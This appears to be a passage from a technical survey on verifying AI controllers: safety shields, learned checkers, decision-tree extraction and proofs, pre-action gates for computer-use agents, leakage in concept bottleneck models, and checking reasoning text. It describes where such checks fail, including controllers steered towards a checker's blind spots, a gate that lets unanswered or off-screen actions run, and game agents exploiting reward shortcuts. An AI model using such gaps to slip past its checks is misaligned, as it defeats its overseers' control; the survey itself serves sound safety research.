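All of these guarantees depend on the model. Suppose a plumber replaces the tank's inlet pipe and up to 3 litres a second now flow in. The shield still allows the controller to open the valve at 93 litres, but three seconds later the level can reach 102 litres, which is more than the tank's capacity of 100. A faulty sensor can also cause an overflow. If it reads 93 litres when the tank contains 95, even the original inflow can raise the level to 101.

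If the environment does something that the model excludes, the game counts as won from then on, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Such an event proves that the model is wrong, so a level that rises by 3 litres in one second could trigger an alarm, although by then it may be too late to prevent an overflow.

Engineers can make the model more cautious. If it included an inflow of 3 litres a second from the start, the shield would block opening the valve above 90 litres instead of 93. But the more possibilities a model includes, the more often the shield blocks useful actions. Könighofer and colleagues warn that an imprecise model can stop a controller from exploring properly and finding its best policy. They also describe Pranger and colleagues' method for adaptive shields, which uses observations to update the model and periodically computes a new shield.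 This corrects errors over time, but it cannot prevent a violation that happens before the data show the error.

Good models are easier to write for valves and braking distances than for people. Online shields, for example, need a probability for each move the other vehicles might make. Those probabilities may come from expert knowledge or past observations, and any errors in them carry over to the computed risks. A model for an airline's agent would have to cover every change that customers and staff can make to a booking while the agent is working on it.

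### Learned checkers

The checker can instead be learned from data, like the controller. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, from human ratings to formal proofs. It compares how few resources each method's verdicts take, and how early and often they come, with how much a good verdict reveals about the task. It concludes that methods that do better on one count tend to do worse on the other. This conclusion is a judgement about a varied literature, since the survey did not test the methods on a common task.

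Formal checkers offer the strongest guarantees in the survey, but only where the rules, the estimate of the robot's state and the assumptions about its motion match reality. One example lets a robot arm move only if it can stop completely before a nearby person could enter its range. This requires a limit on how fast people move and a reliable measurement of where they are. Some checkers also have weaker guarantees in practice than in theory. Wan and colleagues describe a safety filter by So and colleagues whose theorem holds for an exact function. The filter approximates that function with a neural network, and the experiments did not include the extra verification needed to extend the guarantee to the approximation.

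Learned checkers can work where nobody knows how to write the model by hand. In a design by Nakamura and colleagues, one network recognises images of failure, and another, the world model, predicts how each action will change the robot's observations. The program then looks for states from which no action can prevent a failure, much as in the safety game, and overrides actions that would lead to them. The method needs no equations of motion and could cover hazards that are hard to define in a formula. However, if the world model's training data lacks a kind of accident, the model may predict that a dangerous action will go well. Later versions treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, which reduces this risk if the program can identify those states.

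How accurate a learned checker has to be depends on its use. Good average accuracy may be enough for choosing training examples, because occasional errors matter little in a large collection. According to Wan and colleagues, a checker that decides whether an action may run must not be wrong in any region of inputs that a search can find. Reinforcement learning is such a search. If an unsafe action earns more reward and the checker wrongly accepts it in certain states, training will tend to steer the controller towards those states. The same could happen with an incorrect hand-built model, but engineers can inspect its assumptions one at a time.

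Some learned checkers come with a statistical bound on their errors, which researchers obtain by testing the checker on examples with known outcomes. The bound applies only if later cases resemble those examples. It can hold for a controller that no longer changes, but training the controller against the checker changes the cases and invalidates the bound. Wan and colleagues suggest searching deliberately for behaviour that a checker wrongly accepts and reporting how much the search finds. They found no robotics work that had done this for a learned checker.

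## Replacing a learned policy with a program that can be verified

A shield leaves the neural network in control and corrects its choices. Engineers can instead train the network, extract a simpler program that makes similar choices, and put the program in control. A solver can then analyse the whole policy once before deployment, so no checker has to examine each action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies a major barrier to deployment, which extraction avoids by deploying the program instead of the network.

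The simpler program is often a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the current state to choose an action. In the cart-pole task, for example, a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged to it. A tree could test whether the pole leans left, and push left if it does and right if it doesn't. This tree has three nodes, one for the test and a leaf for each of the two actions.

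### How VIPER extracts a tree

Reinforcement learning usually improves a network through many tiny changes to its weights. This is difficult with a decision tree, because a small change to a question either has no effect or switches the action. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore train the network first, then use an algorithm called VIPER to fit a tree to its choices.

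VIPER uses two quantities from the network. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. V(s) is the same total if the network also chooses the action in s. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. The current policy is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
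3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
4. Fit a new tree to the training set with a standard algorithm that adds one question at a time.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. The tree has to collect the states itself because its mistakes can lead to situations the network would never reach, and it needs to learn what to do in them.

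The third step focuses the tree on states where a mistake could lose a lot of reward. Suppose a paddle must stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen, and each step of play earns one point. The values below are invented, and V(s) is 200 in every row.

| State | Q(left) | Q(stay) | Q(right) | V − min Q | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball high and rising | 199 | 200 | 198 | 2 | 0.8% |
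| Ball halfway down, to the left of the paddle | 200 | 190 | 160 | 40 | 16.7% |
| Ball about to land just left of the paddle | 200 | 3 | 2 | 198 | 82.5% |

Ordinary imitation would count a mistake in any of these states equally. VIPER weights each state by how many points the worst action would lose, so it can overstate the loss from a particular mistake. In the second state, for example, staying still would lose only 10 points. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy differs from the best one at a single step and earns nothing, while another differs at almost every step and earns nearly the maximum.

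They prove that, for learners with a suitable convex loss function, this kind of weighting limits the reward lost to roughly T · ε, where T is the length of a run and ε is the average weighted training error. The corresponding limit for DAGGER, an earlier imitation algorithm without the weights, can be T times larger. But the proof does not cover decision trees, so the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

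Results differ on how much the weights help. On the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score with VIPER and one with 7,967 nodes with DAGGER. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) found that trees of the same size performed about equally well with either method. Its experiments used a different kind of tree and limited the number of leaves instead of the depth, which may explain the difference.

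### From a tree to a proof

The cart-pole's state s consists of the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. Suppose the three-node tree pushes left (a = −1) when θ ≤ 0 and right (a = 1) otherwise. To find out whether the pole can lean further than a limit y₀ within ten steps, a program writes down these constraints:

```
Start:    x, v, θ and ω are all between −0.05 and 0.05 at t = 0
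Tree:     (θ ≤ 0 and a = −1) or (θ > 0 and a = 1)   at each step
Motion:   next s = A·s + B·a                        at each step
Failure:  |θ| > y₀                                  at some step up to t = 10
```

A and B are tables of fixed numbers that describe the physics. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which here means values that satisfy all four lines.

Solvers handle these constraints well because each line consists of linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The second line has one alternative for each leaf of the tree, so a 31-node tree has 16 alternatives. Many neural networks can also be written this way, but the number of alternatives can double with each additional neuron.

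Bastani and colleagues used the Z3 solver on a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off the walls and a single paddle. A game can last indefinitely, so they couldn't check it step by step to the end. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. This proof would cover a game of any length, because it applies again each time the ball returns.

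The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the first attempt to prove that it never loses failed. Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Adding a question at the top of the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the controller never loses.

| Task | Tree | What the solver established | Method and time |
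|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes before repair | The ball never gets past the paddle | Z3, under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for 10 steps | Z3, 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, balancing in place | 3 nodes, with a formula in each leaf | The system settles into balance from any state close to it | Sum-of-squares optimisation, 3.9 seconds |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small changes to five sampled states do not change the action | Linear programming, under 2.9 seconds per state |

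These results vary widely in strength. The first covers every game in which the ball has a certain minimum vertical speed. Both cart-pole results hold for approximations of the physics, and the first of them covers only 10 steps of a 200-step task. The last result covers only robustness at five states and doesn't show that the controller wins, because the researchers had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics. For comparison, Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, took 12 to 649 seconds per state on four of the five states for a network trained on the same game, and didn't finish the fifth within an hour.

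The third result, stability, also required a different teacher. The original network and its tree both earned the maximum reward for keeping the pole up, but neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore extracted a new tree from a conventional controller designed for stability.

The guarantees apply only to the trees. The network did not make the mistake that Z3 found in simplified Pong, but the researchers could not tell whether it made others. If engineers keep the network in control and use the tree only to explain it, the proof provides no protection.

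### Retraining on counterexamples

Bastani and colleagues repaired their tree by hand. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automates the repair. It starts with trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, rather than by imitating a network, and alternates between verifying them and training them further.

For cart-pole, the verifier represents a set of states as a box, which gives a range for each state variable. The tree's questions split the box into pieces, and the tree assigns one action to each. For each piece, the verifier computes a new box containing every state the system could reach one step later, then repeats the process. Because the boxes contain every reachable state, a "safe" verdict is a proof. An "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, because the boxes over-approximate and can include states the system cannot reach.

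By the time a box crosses the safety limit, it is too late to recover, so the program traces the violation back through earlier steps. Half of the new training runs start from the states it finds, which ordinary training might never encounter.

On cart-pole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7 out of 200. Training without the counterexamples took ten rounds to reach the level that VESPA reached in two. In a second task, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the method produced a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position.

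A high reward was a poor guide to what could be proved about a tree. None of the cart-pole trees with a near-maximal reward passed verification for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Some of these trees may still be safe, since the verifier can raise false alarms or run out of memory. The verifier's workload grows with the size of the tree, the number of state variables and the number of steps.

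### Trees that people can read

A solver can analyse a tree with hundreds of nodes in seconds, but a person can't keep track of a tree that large. Kohler and colleagues point out that although one can always trace which rules led a VIPER tree to an action, people can't work through a deep tree's decisions themselves.

Reading a policy can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in the specification. Kohler and colleagues turned their trees into short Python programs and found that one of the six tests in a Pong program used the opponent's height instead of the ball's. The two heights are almost always the same in normal play, so a solver would have found the problem only if the specification covered an opponent that behaves differently. After the researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, the program also played well against an opponent that stood still after returning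 the ball.

In Seaquest, the submarine game, the original reward did not encourage the player to bring rescued divers to the surface. Adding one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver on board raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. Kohler and colleagues tested these edits but did not prove anything about them. In a survey of 19 machine-learning practitioners, their Pong program scored higher for interpretability than policies from three other methods.

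Researchers who want readable trees often limit tree size from the start. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together. It allows at most six questions between the top of a tree and any action, which still permits up to 64 leaves.

Imitation can be a bad way to choose a decision tree's questions when the tree must be small. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) instead uses a solver to choose all the questions and actions together to maximise the reward. In one of the paper's 13 tasks, an agent crosses a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes in it. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the solver's tree scored 0.68. VIPER's tree used some of its leaves for a part of the grid that VIPER's teacher often visited but the tree itself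 never reached.

Trees with at most seven questions came close to the best policy of any size in 8 of the 13 tasks. In 7 tasks, the solver proved within two hours that no tree of that size could do better. However, the method needs a complete table of states and transitions. VIPER also did better on tic-tac-toe (0.80 against 0.43), which has 2,424 states. The proofs are about reward, so they guarantee safety only as far as the reward captures it.

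Another way to get a smaller tree is to accept slightly worse performance. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose a tolerance ε and searches for a small tree T with |V(T) − V*| ≤ ε, where V(T) is the tree's expected result from the starting state and V* is the best possible result. Storm, a program that computes such values from a model with known probabilities, checks the tree before the tool returns it.

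In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a repair site on a hillside without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sending it downhill instead. An exact copy of the best policy needs 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant decisions, such as those for places the robot never reaches, reduces this to 21 without any loss. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough for a policy that moves the robot up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down. The robot sometimes slides into an obstacle on the way up, but the policy's chance of success is at most 0.1 percentage points below the best possible. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens when the robot hits something.

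### The need for a symbolic state

The main objection to extraction is that it works only when the state is already a short list of meaningful quantities. The trees above test positions and speeds. Kohler and colleagues read these values from the simulated game console's memory, much as the Seaquest shield did, but a robot with a camera would need another neural network to estimate them.

Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems because, they argue, most verification needs a model of the environment in terms of such quantities anyway, and these models exist for most real robots. This seems right, since a requirement that a car keep its distance has to refer to distance. But the network that interprets the camera images remains in the trusted computing base.

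The list of quantities can also be incomplete. Kohler and colleagues note that an agent can't learn to surface in time in Seaquest if the state omits the oxygen level. In Ms. Pac-Man, a program that extracts objects may treat the maze walls as background, although the player needs them to navigate.

Size is a separate problem. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for a simulated running robot that earned 96% of the network's reward, but the tree had 9,757 nodes and they reported no proof about it. Kohler and colleagues' programs, with up to 64 nodes, failed to control two other simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. Trees can therefore imitate some fairly complex controllers, but the proofs described here about whole runs are for systems with five or fewer quantities.

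A decision tree could easily encode an airline's cancellation rule, because flight status and booking age are already symbolic, but it could not interpret the customer's message. For such tasks, a program has to call a neural network for the parts it cannot express as rules.

### Code policies written by language models

Trees also choose only one action at a time and cannot, on their own, express a procedure with repeated steps. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a small language with loops and conditions to control an agent in a grid world. The method first trains a network on randomly generated programs to represent those with similar behaviour as nearby points, then searches among these points for a program that earns a high reward. In the paper's tests, the resulting programs did better than neural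 policies, and people could read and edit them. Loops make proofs harder, however, because a solver can't list every step of a loop that may run indefinitely. The proof needs either a limit on the number of repetitions or an argument like the one about the ball returning to the upper half of the screen.

Language models can now write such programs directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for office tasks that people repeat with different inputs. An agent first attempts the task by operating the computer step by step. A language model turns the attempt into a script, other models judge test runs of the script, and a coding model revises it after a failure. In one task, the first script was meant to turn every slide's background blue but changed only one. A model detected this from the screenshots, and the revised script changed all of them.

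The scripts combine two kinds of operation, called primitives. Symbolic primitives, such as keyboard shortcuts and file commands, run without a model. Neural primitives use a model to find a button from its description or to decide whether the screen meets a condition.

The researchers tested the scripts on two sets of computer tasks, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, running each task three times:

| Tasks and model | Average success, agent | Average success, script | All three runs succeed, agent | All three runs succeed, script | Agent's cost per run, relative to script |
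|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 29.2% | 13.6% | 26.0% | 15× |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 48.7% | 29.6% | 42.6% | 65× |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 53.6% | 34.6% | 50.4% | 67× |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 72.9% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 217× |

The scripts mainly improved consistency. On OSWorld, they had a slightly lower average success rate than the agent, but they succeeded in all three runs on more tasks. The savings covered the cost of writing a script after 3 to 27 runs. On a harder set of tasks, which take skilled people more than an hour on average, the scripts succeeded in all three runs on 16.8% of tasks and the agent on 22.4%. Those scripts averaged 970 lines, and converting the agent's long attempts into scripts introduced mistakes.

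None of this is a proof. A solver could check the order of a script's operations by considering both possible answers to each neural condition, but it could not prove that the model will click the right button. Suh and colleagues instead add a learned gate, which they call a pre-action verifier. Before each primitive that changes something on the computer, a vision-language model receives the task, the proposed action, an explanation of its purpose, the current screen and a list of earlier actions. The model estimates the probability that the action should not run now, and the gate blocks the action if that probability reaches a threshold.

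To test the gate, the researchers started correct scripts from unexpected states, such as with a window closed, which produced 24 actions that the gate should have blocked. With one model, the gate let 17 of the 24 through and interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs. With another, it let 6 through but interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of correct runs, depending on the setting. The test did not include deliberate attacks.

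The gate also lacks complete mediation. If the model answers neither yes nor no, the action runs. Actions that don't appear on the screen, such as sending an email directly through a mail service's API, need a separate safeguard.

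## Exposing intermediate steps: concept layers and reasoning text

When the input is an image, the trees in the previous section need another network to supply the named quantities they test. A concept bottleneck model includes such a network, which estimates a list of human-defined concepts from the input. The model then makes its prediction from the list. For example, a model that identifies birds might first estimate whether the bird has black wings and whether it is medium-sized.

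### How a concept bottleneck model works

The model has two parts. The encoder g turns an input x into k concept values, ĉ = g(x). Each value usually estimates the probability that the concept is present. The predictor f then turns these values into a label, ŷ = f(ĉ). It is often linear, which means it multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results.

To train the model, engineers need examples with both the true concepts c and the true label y. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three training methods, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020:

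- Independent training fits the encoder to the true concepts, and separately fits the predictor to the true concepts and labels.
- Sequential training fits the encoder first, then fits the predictor to the encoder's estimates.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising λ · L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y).

L_c measures the error in the concepts, L_y measures the error in the label, and λ sets the weight of the concept error. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network, and nothing in training makes its middle layer match the concepts. Only independent training fits the predictor without using the encoder's output.

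The concept layer lets people inspect what the model has recognised and correct its mistakes. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. If the encoder misses the black wings, an ornithologist can set that value to 1 and the predictor will produce a new label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who has already noticed bone spurs on an X-ray and enters them as a hint before the model runs.

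Finally, people can write rules in terms of the concepts. Suppose a model classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant from 18 yes-or-no concepts, and a hospital requires that it never label a lesion benign if the concept "irregular border" is present. The predictor has only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible inputs, so a program can check the rule by trying all of them. If the check passes, the predictor is certain to follow the rule, but the encoder could still miss an irregular border.

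### A misalignment in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces SCoBots, game-playing agents with two concept layers. The first layer lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour. The second uses fixed functions to compute relations between them, such as distances. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values, and the VIPER algorithm then converts it into a decision tree. On nine Atari games, the agents scored about as well as or better than networks that read the screen directly.

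The Pong agent also scored well, but its tree showed that it chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, rather than by following the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

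To confirm this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of the networks that read the screen. Those networks evidently had the same problem, but importance maps, the usual way of inspecting them, had not revealed it. These maps highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's choice, and they had marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play.

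Delfosse and colleagues repaired the agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The retrained agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In the game Kangaroo, the agents earned more by punching monkeys on the bottom floor than by climbing up to rescue a baby kangaroo. The researchers used the concept layer to add a reward for moving towards the baby, and the agents then completed the level.

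The concept layer made both repairs easy, but people still had to notice the problems. Kohler and colleagues, for example, found the same dependence on the opponent in their own Pong program. Delfosse and colleagues' agents also got their objects from the game's memory, almost without error. When the researchers simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and slightly misplaced the others, neural-network versions of the agents still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo.

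Deleting the opponent worked because the agent had no other view of the screen and because fixed functions computed the concepts. In most concept bottleneck models, the encoder is a trained network, and its concept values can contain information beyond the concepts they are named for.

### How concept values leak information

Leakage is information that passes through a concept layer without being part of the meaning of the concepts. Suppose an airline's model reads customers' letters and decides whether a refund is due. It has two concepts, "the airline cancelled the flight" (c₁) and "the booking was less than 24 hours old" (c₂), and a refund is due if either is true. After joint training, the encoder might produce these values for the first concept:

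| c₁ | c₂ | Refund due | Encoder's value for c₁ | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |

The rounded value is correct in every row, so the encoder would get a perfect score on a test of concept accuracy. But 0.1 and 0.4 both round to "not cancelled", and the difference between them still indicates whether a refund is due. The predictor can ignore the second concept and pay whenever the first value is above 0.25.

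This makes interventions unreliable. Suppose a staff member sees the 0.4 in the second row, checks the records and correctly sets the value to 0. The predictor then refuses a refund the customer should get. A rule such as "pay if the booking is less than 24 hours old" would also be hard to enforce through the second concept, since the predictor doesn't use it.

Researchers define leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits of uncertainty about B that knowing A removes. Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the encoder's value for it, and Y is the label. Espinosa Zarlenga gives these two conditions:

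- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), for another concept j

If the four rows above are equally likely, the true first concept provides 0.31 bits of information about the refund, and the encoder's value provides 0.81 bits, which is enough to determine the refund exactly. The true first concept provides no information about the second, but the encoder's value provides 0.5 bits. The example therefore has both kinds of leakage.

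Parisini and colleagues used the same "either is true" function to compare a hard model, which uses independent training and rounds its concepts, with two jointly trained models, which pass on probabilities. The hard model's values for the first concept were mostly close to 0 or 1. In the jointly trained model with λ = 1, these values also varied with the second concept and the label. In the one with λ = 0.01, they resembled the label more than the first concept.

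Accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. On one set of synthetic images, two jointly trained models that differed only in λ both scored 100% on the concepts and 100% on the label. Replacing every predicted concept value with the true 0 or 1 left one model's label accuracy unchanged but reduced the other's by 67 percentage points, even though the predicted values had already rounded to the correct ones. In a standard concept bottleneck model, such a drop is clear evidence of leakage, but a model whose accuracy does not drop may still leak.

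Parisini and colleagues therefore measure the extra information directly. Their task-leakage score for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. The refund example scores 0.62. Across eight datasets, the average score had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.84 with the accuracy lost under intervention. Their corresponding score for inter-concept leakage was usually a weaker predictor.

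They also tested what causes leakage. Leakage fell as λ increased, but never to zero, and when λ was above about 10, the models often failed to learn the task. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear predictor that could not express the true relationship between the concepts and the label increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons. In both cases, the encoder can reduce the model's errors by encoding the missing information in the concept values.

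An incomplete list of concepts may be the most worrying cause in practice. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the images contain some trace of the spread, the encoder may include it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

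### Side channels and richer concepts

When the named concepts are not enough for an accurate prediction, some designers deliberately add a side channel. This changes the predictor from f(ĉ) to f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a set of unnamed values that the network computes from the raw input. The concept layer then lacks complete mediation, as the term is used for reference monitors, because information can reach the predictor without passing through a named concept. Parisini and colleagues warn that a predictor may rely on the unnamed values so heavily that the model is equivalent to an ordinary network.

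Concept embedding models have a less visible version of the same problem. They represent each concept by a list of numbers rather than a single number. Training only requires that the concept's presence can be predicted from the list, so the list can also carry other information. In an experiment by the models' designers, which Parisini and colleagues cite, removing up to 90% of the concepts from a bird-recognition model left its accuracy essentially unchanged.

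### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round each concept's value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor, and to train the encoder and predictor independently. In the refund example, 0.1 and 0.4 would both become 0, and the predictor would have to use the second concept. Even then, the encoder may use the wrong evidence to identify a concept. Margeloiu and colleagues, whose work Espinosa Zarlenga discusses, found that an accurate concept encoder doesn't necessarily use only the features that define the concept.

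*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes a different remedy, adding a penalty to the training objective for any information in a concept's internal value that the true concept does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is the squared distance between that value and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This pushes the value towards the same number for all inputs with the same concept label. A weight γ sets how strict the penalty is.

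To measure leakage, they left some image attributes out of the list of concepts, then tested how well another network could recover those attributes from the concept layer. The leakage figures below are the average share of uncertainty about these attributes that the layer removes, beyond what the true concepts explain. The "hard" model rounds its concept values and predicts each concept using the others.

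| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strict penalty | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, hard model | Accuracy, strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (synthetic) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (synthetic) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
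| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the task is to name an object's shape, and the true concepts contain little information about it. The ordinary models still named the shape almost perfectly, so most of their accuracy must have come from leakage. Removing the leakage lowered accuracy by about 70 to 75 percentage points. On the photographs, the strict penalty lowered accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.1 points, but it also removed less leakage, and on CIFAR-10 it removed barely any. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely for varied images.

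The penalty hardly affected how well the models recognised the concepts. On the bird photographs, for example, concept accuracy fell from 96.3% to 95.8%. In some cases a weaker penalty was a good compromise. On Shapes3D, the weakest setting reduced leakage from 18.1% to 2.5% and kept accuracy at 100%.

Another approach is to find the leakage and confine it to part of the model. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) first train a decision tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. They then try to split the examples in each leaf further using the encoder's probabilities, keeping the same minimum number of examples per leaf. If a further split improves the prediction, the probabilities must contain information that the yes-or-no answers do not, and the size of the improvement measures the leakage at that leaf.

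If the refund tree had used only the first concept, the leaf for "not cancelled" would contain both customers who are due a refund and those who are not. A new question, "is the value above 0.25?", would separate them, and a reader of the tree would see that the decision depends on a probability instead of a fact. The method keeps such questions in the tree, but only at leaves where the concepts were not enough. An engineer could prove rules about the other leaves and send cases that reach these ones to a person.

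Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage more narrowly than the per-concept conditions above. Their measure is I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the encoder's values add about the label once all the true concepts are known. The refund model has no leakage by this definition, because its two true concepts determine the label. Yet correcting one of them still produces a wrong decision, so a low score alone does not show that interventions are safe.

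### Whether to remove leakage

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual training objective never creates a bottleneck. It rewards each component for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so in principle a single component could encode the entire input. Their experiments support this, since even information useless for the task reached the concept layer. On Shapes3D, an ordinary model's concept layer removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which has no bearing on its shape.

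Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that models leak but argues that eliminating all leakage would make them impractical. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a predictor that uses only those concepts will often be inaccurate. He defines leakage as benign if it meets two conditions. The concept layer must carry the information about the label that the true concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part that an intervention changes.

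To encourage this, he adds a second training loss, the error in the label when every concept has its true value. He proves that minimising this loss satisfies the first condition under certain assumptions, including that an intervention changes only the concept it targets. He has no such proof for the second condition, but suggests that networks tend to meet it because doing so is simpler than the alternatives.

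He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 standard concepts. One model, trained with the extra loss, had 500 unnamed values alongside these concepts. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without leakage, and recognised the concepts about equally well. Correcting its concepts also increased its accuracy. A model of the same design trained without the extra loss did not benefit from corrections.

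Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in each model's predictor for each species. The leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.3 of the five on average, almost as many as two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point (4.5). This is reasonable evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts normally. But 500 smaller weights can add up, and the 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unnamed values determine many of the predictions.

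The two papers largely answer different questions. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that a leaky model can be accurate and respond well to corrections, so leakage alone is not a reason to reject a model that experts use as an assistant. He does not try to refute the concern that leakage helps models learn misleading shortcuts, and he accepts that it may make interventions fail on unfamiliar data. Almudévar and colleagues show that a layer with named components doesn't restrict the information available to the predictor.

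This second point matters more for a checker. A proof that the predictor never calls a lesion with an irregular border benign can cover all 262,144 combinations only if the predictor receives only 18 yes-or-no values. With leakage, the proof must also cover every probability and every unnamed value. However, some rules don't depend on the predictor. If a separate program blocks the label "benign" whenever the encoder reports an irregular border, the rule holds for any predictor, and the main requirement is that the encoder recognise the border.

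Parisini and colleagues recommend testing whether the concepts are sufficient before building the model, by training several predictors on the true concepts. If none is accurate enough and no more concepts are available, they conclude that the task does not suit this approach. This is sensible where the concepts are meant to provide a guarantee, but it rules out many tasks because lists of concepts are often incomplete.

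### Reasoning text as an interface

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text is a looser interface than a concept layer because it has no fixed list of values. The model may consider a hypothesis, drop it and return to it later.

Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, describe a system that checks such text while the model is still writing it:

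1. At intervals, the system copies the text so far and asks the model, in a separate run, to list certain state variables. For a maze, these include the moves made so far.
2. Ordinary code checks the variables against each rule and returns true, false or undetermined.
3. The model continues writing in the meantime. If a rule returns false, the system discards what the model wrote after the copy, inserts an explanation of the error and lets it continue from there.
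4. If the model still fails after five corrections, the system returns no solution.

For example, a shop's policy might say that refunds for cancelled orders must go back to the original method of payment. The check compares the original method with where the agent intends to send the money. It returns true if they match, false if they differ, and undetermined if the original method has not yet come up. The agent has to wait for the result before making a tool call that changes something, such as the refund.

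The researchers compared this with giving the same checkers only the finished answer. They used a version of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model from 2025, and allowed up to four attempts:

| Task | Checking the answer only | Checking the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a maze | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Spatial relations on a map | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Writing verified code | 64.0% | 76.5% |

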